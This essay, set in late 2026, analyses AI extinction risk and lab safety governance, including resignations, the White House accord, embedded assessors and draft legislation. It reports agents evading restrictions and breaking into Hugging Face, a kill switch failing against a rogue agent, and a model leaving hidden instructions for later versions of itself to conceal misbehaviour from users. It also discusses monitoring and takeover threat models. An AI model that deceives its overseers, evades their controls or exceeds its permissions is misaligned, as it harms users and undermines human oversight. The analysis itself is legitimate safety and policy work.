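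It is only some evidence, because a weapon doesn't have to pass a safety trial. The people who worry also imagine an attacker that can try again. If ten steps each succeed 80% of the time, a single attempt has about an 11% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is about 90%. Xing's argument then depends on whether somebody would notice the failures. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, thinks a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks it could use an automated laboratory.

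Killing everyone would be much harder than killing a very large number of people. Some people live on remote islands, in submarines and at polar stations, and a disease that kills quickly has less time to spread. So a sceptic can accept that AI might help cause a terrible epidemic and still think extinction very unlikely. The best reply is that an AI that had already taken over would have years to kill the survivors, or might make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing other goals. That requires a takeover first, so the probability of extinction shouldn't be confused with the probability of takeover.

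Many researchers have more immediate concerns. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when more than 4,000 of them were asked an open question about their main worry, only 3% named extinction by out-of-control AI, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. AI Impacts notes that only 4% of those invited to that survey took part. The result is compatible with AI Impacts' own survey, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something she expects to happen next year. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and fewer than half were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

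### Does the disagreement call for caution?

Uncertainty about the risk of extinction doesn't make the risk small, though sceptics sometimes treat the wide range of estimates as a reason to ignore them all. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that Irving is right and it is 50%. Your own estimate should then be about 5%. To get below 1%, you would have to put the chance that Irving is right at less than about 1 in 55, which takes a lot of confidence on a subject where everyone admits to guessing.

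But the same arithmetic could justify almost anything. If somebody announced that mobile phones had a 50% chance of ending the world, a listener who gave her one chance in ten of being right would also end up at 5%. She deserves far less than one in ten, because she has no good argument. How much weight Irving deserves likewise depends on his reasons, such as what he has seen of models cheating and of methods failing to stop them, and not on how widely opinions vary.

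Caution could also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if slowing AI by a year delayed a complete cure by a year, about 10 million more people would die. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would otherwise end all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. Both thresholds are much smaller than most of the estimates in the table, though a sceptic who puts the whole risk at 0.1% could reject the delay in either case.

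Even if Irving's estimate is right, a year's delay might not reduce the risk. That would depend on how the labs and their rivals used the time.

This may be why researchers who are worried about AI don't agree on how fast to go. In the December 2024 survey, 34% were most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than it was then, 29% preferred the current speed and 34% wanted it slower, Portfolio reports. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a different survey, in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, so they don't prove that opinion has shifted. But 72% of the earlier group already wanted more research on AI safety, which is easier to agree on because it is useful whether the risk is 1%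 or 50%.

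## What would very careful steps look like, and which have the labs taken?

Ceron Uribe does not define "very careful steps" in his published words. David Robinson, who worked in the same Safety Systems team at OpenAI, was more specific a few days later. In three and a half years at the company, Robinson led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* gives the essay's title as *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Robinson described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care its work now needs.

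Robinson, quoted by thezvi, said that AI companies should draw on safety experts from other fields and that, before building much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching. He wanted labs to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports". As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aeroplanes in the air or reactors from melting down.

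### What reactors and airliners need before they operate

An American nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can run. The NRC reviews the design and keeps its own inspectors at the plant. It can also shut a plant down even if there has been no accident, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty.

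Aircraft makers have to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this rate because showing it with test flights would take about three billion hours without a crash, or 340,000 years for a single plane. If three hydraulic systems each fail once in 1,000 hours for unrelated reasons, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

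Failures can share a cause. In 1989, fragments of one broken engine cut all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa, and 112 people died. Investigators from a separate agency that neither builds nor regulates planes worked out what had happened. The regulator then ordered a change to the DC-10 so that some hydraulic fluid would remain after similar damage.

Labs could copy much of this now. In July, one OpenAI team had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who later needed the information didn't have it. A reactor engineer would recognise that problem without knowing about neural networks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson also cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. The standard remedy is a second way of stopping the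 agent, built by different people on different equipment.

### Where the comparison fails

The calculation for the hydraulic systems works because engineers know how often a pump fails and why, but nobody can calculate from a model's internal numbers how often it will disobey. Robinson accepts this, and told Ezra Klein in an interview that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one, because "we don't know how" to do it. Experts from other industries could therefore greatly improve how a lab is run but still be unable to certify its models.

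Another difference from pumps is that OpenAI's agents looked for ways round their restrictions. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards could therefore make them seem much safer together than they are. If a model can find the one case that all its monitors miss, it doesn't matter much how rare that case would be by chance.

Another difference is that a check before release would come too late for some of the worst risks from AI models. A model can do damage during training or testing, as the July attack showed, and researchers at the lab may use it for months before customers can. A reactor is fairly harmless until it is fuelled, so an operating licence required before then comes early enough.

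Aviation also learned from crashes, and it could make later planes safer because the industry survived each crash. Robinson argued that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown. That is a reason to be stricter than the nuclear industry, but AI developers may not be able to investigate a disaster afterward, which is how the nuclear industry learned best. thezvi thinks Robinson's proposals would have suited the models of six months earlier but would be inadequate for superintelligence. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed with Robinson's main point, calling it "substantial and correct".

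### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. Robinson's essay largely attacked this method, and he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*).

The case for the method is that tests miss rare failures, which soon turn up in a product with millions of users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained for very long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents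 had broken into Hugging Face.

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, regrets having helped to popularise iterative deployment. He objects to labs releasing models with flaws they already know about, which speeds up the launch but teaches people little. He accepts releasing models to learn what a lab can only learn from experience. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a "massive success". He argued that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment.

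These positions are closer than they sound. Gradual release is a good way to find faults that do a little damage each time and leave evidence behind, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, but a bad way to find out whether an agent will copy itself to computers its owner can't reach. Robinson is right that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", but whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the failures can get, which was easier to judge when models could only write text.

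OpenAI has taken precautions besides release. It told reporters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, on its latest models while it strengthened safeguards (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). In the week of Robinson's essay, it also shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its own safety tests, presumably the stronger model that it said on 28 September it was holding back.

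Shelving the launch is the closest any of the labs has publicly come to acting like a regulator refusing a licence. It is good evidence that OpenAI's test results can lead it to make a decision that costs it money. But OpenAI wrote the tests, graded them and decided how to respond, so nobody outside the company could have stopped the launch if it had chosen to go ahead.

### The White House accord

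On 29 September, the day Reuters published Ceron Uribe's remarks, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is just Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

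1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

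This resembles the way banks organise their controls, and unlike a check before release, it covers training. If the companies do it properly, a warning like the one OpenAI overlooked in May should reach someone with the authority to act on it. But the information would mostly benefit people inside the company. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings, and none sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

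Nobody can enforce the accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain what it would do (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump*). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

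The companies also choose their own auditors. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another an easy one, and both would have kept their word. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her own firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would profit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but her question is still the right one. Aviation's nominally independent review failed when the manufacturer did too much of the reviewing. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

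Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, although he had called Amodei's safety concerns a "distraction". He argued that companies already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do, and that labs should shut down if their experiments become unsafe. In November California sued OpenAI, and California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A lawsuit can make a company pay for damage and be more careful next time, but it is much less useful against a harm too large for any company to pay for.

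### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The accord's third layer overlaps with an earlier, stronger promise. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table gives the main terms, which thezvi collected from the announcements.

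| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
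| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of models before release. Under these new agreements, assessors will also examine training and internal use, where July's trouble began, and some will see training data, unreleased models and records of what the monitors flagged.

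Apollo has the most ambitious task, which is to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. OpenAI has already found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and bad behaviour from users, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* ("OpenAI will admit independent auditors to its AI models to check for sabotage").

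OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, called an attestation, before publishing anything it learned only by talking to staff, unless it can establish the fact independently.

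Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two days to finish a training run on time. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's records, it can report the gap. If there are no records and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule stops assessors from publishing gossip as fact. It also gives OpenAI the most control over the kind of evidence that would show whether a race had caused a lab to cut corners, since people often agree to a shortcut in conversation and leave no record.

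Some sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that METR's heavily redacted public report on its work at Anthropic lacked rigour. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, blames much of that on the redactions. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the assessor, and Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. An assessor that needs to be invited back also has some reason to stay on good terms with the lab, even if it takes no money.

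thezvi welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors are there for short pilots, can't read the company's Slack messages and may talk only to certain people. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and had also asked to study internal incidents, and it got a single training run. OpenAI may also limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

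OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge. Transluce's second visit would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, which is close to what an outsider would most like to know. But OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, and thezvi noticed that it didn't mention Altman's promise. An employee's access isn't limited to an agreed scope for each project, as access under these terms is, so "employee-level access" would be a very loose description of them.

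An NRC inspector stays at a plant for years, answers to the government and can have the plant closed, while Apollo's team will stay four months and has no comparable power. If OpenAI keeps releasing a new top model about every 75 days, it will probably release at least one more before Apollo finishes. Apollo's reports could still be valuable, since a training method that rewards deception will probably affect more than one model, but customers won't learn from them whether the newest model is safe.

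### The three dismissals

In early October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the first two authors of the 2025 paper that urged labs to keep monitoring their models' reasoning. According to thezvi, all three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

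The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons OpenAI gave for dismissing the researchers were probably a pretext. OpenAI gave each researcher a different reason, in meetings all held at 2pm, and only afterward mentioned a larger breach, which it would not describe. Later reporting in the Wall Street Journal suggested that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. Three people can break the same policy in different ways, so the differing reasons are only weak evidence of a pretext. A company may also have good legal grounds for keeping quiet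 about a leak. What both sides have made public isn't enough to tell who is right.

The dismissals could discourage staff under either account. Ceron Uribe's published remarks contain an opinion and no company secrets, so the rule OpenAI says it enforced wouldn't cover them. Achiam publicly agreed with much of Robinson's criticism while working there, so staff can evidently say that OpenAI needs to improve. But if employees can't tell what the three did wrong, cautious ones will avoid anything that might be confidential. They could still say on camera that the labs are racing, but they would be less likely to say which test their team had to shorten, the kind of detail that would let outsiders check the claim.

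The same caution could weaken the embedded assessments, since OpenAI's engineers will have to decide how frankly to talk to Apollo or METR. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised something much better, and nobody had a good answer.

### The joint paper on self-improvement

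Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argued in early September that development should go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows, and that mandatory standards might involve outside auditors, governments or international bodies (Kumari, 2026, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Later that month he and Anthropic's Jack Clark joined 20 other authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in a paper on what governments should do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration in which years of AI progress happen in months or less.

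They think this is possible but uncertain. They cite estimates that, once AI did all the research, each doubling of research effort would produce between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. That puts *b*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8, low enough for progress to keep speeding up. If nothing else got in the way, they calculate, AI would be advancing ten times as fast after about a year and a half. They say that a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent this and that the evidence is mixed.

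Chan and colleagues first recommend that governments find out what is happening inside the labs. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The public knows this because Anthropic chose to publish it. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI used inside a company or don't specify what the company must report. They suggest requiring companies to report the figures on research spending and automation that Cunningham and colleagues asked for, along with how staff oversee the AI and what goes wrong.

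Governments could also require outsiders to test a model before a lab uses it internally, or place auditors inside the companies. Chan and colleagues point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US regulator of national banks as examples. This would fix the timing problem with a check before release, which can come after the lab has already started using the model internally.

The second recommendation is to prepare ways to limit the speed. Governments could let a lab expand its automated research only if it had adequate monitoring, or cap how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also arrange with data centres to pause particular workloads, and keep some systems on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours. The third recommendation is to prepare for the consequences,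 such as by making emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control.

The paper proposes the most detailed careful steps that senior people at rival labs have publicly agreed on, and several would work even if nobody could yet align a superintelligence. But it is advice to governments and doesn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of its proposals are for governments to "consider", with no thresholds or dates. OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ Pachocki and Clark, could publish nearly all the suggested figures now without waiting for a law.

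### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic privately circulated a proposal for a law, which then leaked. Wiblin describes its terms for letting the federal government halt the training of a model. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the government's experts. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

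To stop a model for a year, the government would have to win about eight times in a row. With a 90% chance each time, it would have a 43% chance of winning all eight. Wiblin also doubts whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as "present or impending", the wording in the draft.

The NRC closed Peach Bottom over sleeping operators without having to show that a meltdown was imminent. A nuclear operator has to satisfy the regulator that its plant is safe, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous. Whoever carries the burden of proof will usually lose, because even the makers of the technology can't fully inspect it. The government would also need to know about the danger in time, and it could hardly have sought an order during the July attack, when OpenAI itself didn't know that its agents were responsible.

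The draft would also stop American states from requiring labs to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents, which would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Another clause mentions the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but it isn't connected to the part that overrides state law. As written, states would keep that power, though Wiblin suspects the drafters meant to remove it.

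Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the bill. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and blamed the trouble on communication. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. Those powers wouldn't let states stop a model themselves.

Wiblin's sympathetic explanation for the high bar is that some Trump administration officials have been very hostile to Anthropic, and might use a broad power to halt models to extract political favours while ignoring real dangers. That concern is serious, and the joint paper also warns about favouritism, but it explains the demanding judge better than the limits on the states. As Wiblin points out, letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court would keep the judge and remove the dependence on one Cabinet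 member. Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A lab that believes this ought to want someone able to stop a more reckless competitor before the danger is imminent.

### Agreements between countries

A national law wouldn't bind a lab in another country. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The alerts could help a lab check its own systems the same day it learned how another company's agents had escaped. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and signatories could easily disagree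 about when testing is appropriate.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended that meeting but did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, so they have made the most promises, but neither document gives anyone the power to enforce those promises.

The United States and China have agreed to less in writing. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China, in its account, said AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race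 has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Neither government has announced any limit on training or a way to check what the other side's labs are doing. Of the measures they discussed, the incident channel would do the most to reveal danger early, because a government could use it to say that an attack came from a runaway agent and not from its army. But the government would first have to know where the attack came from. In July, OpenAI took four days to connect its own agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced, and until then Washington could not have told Beijing that those agents were involved.
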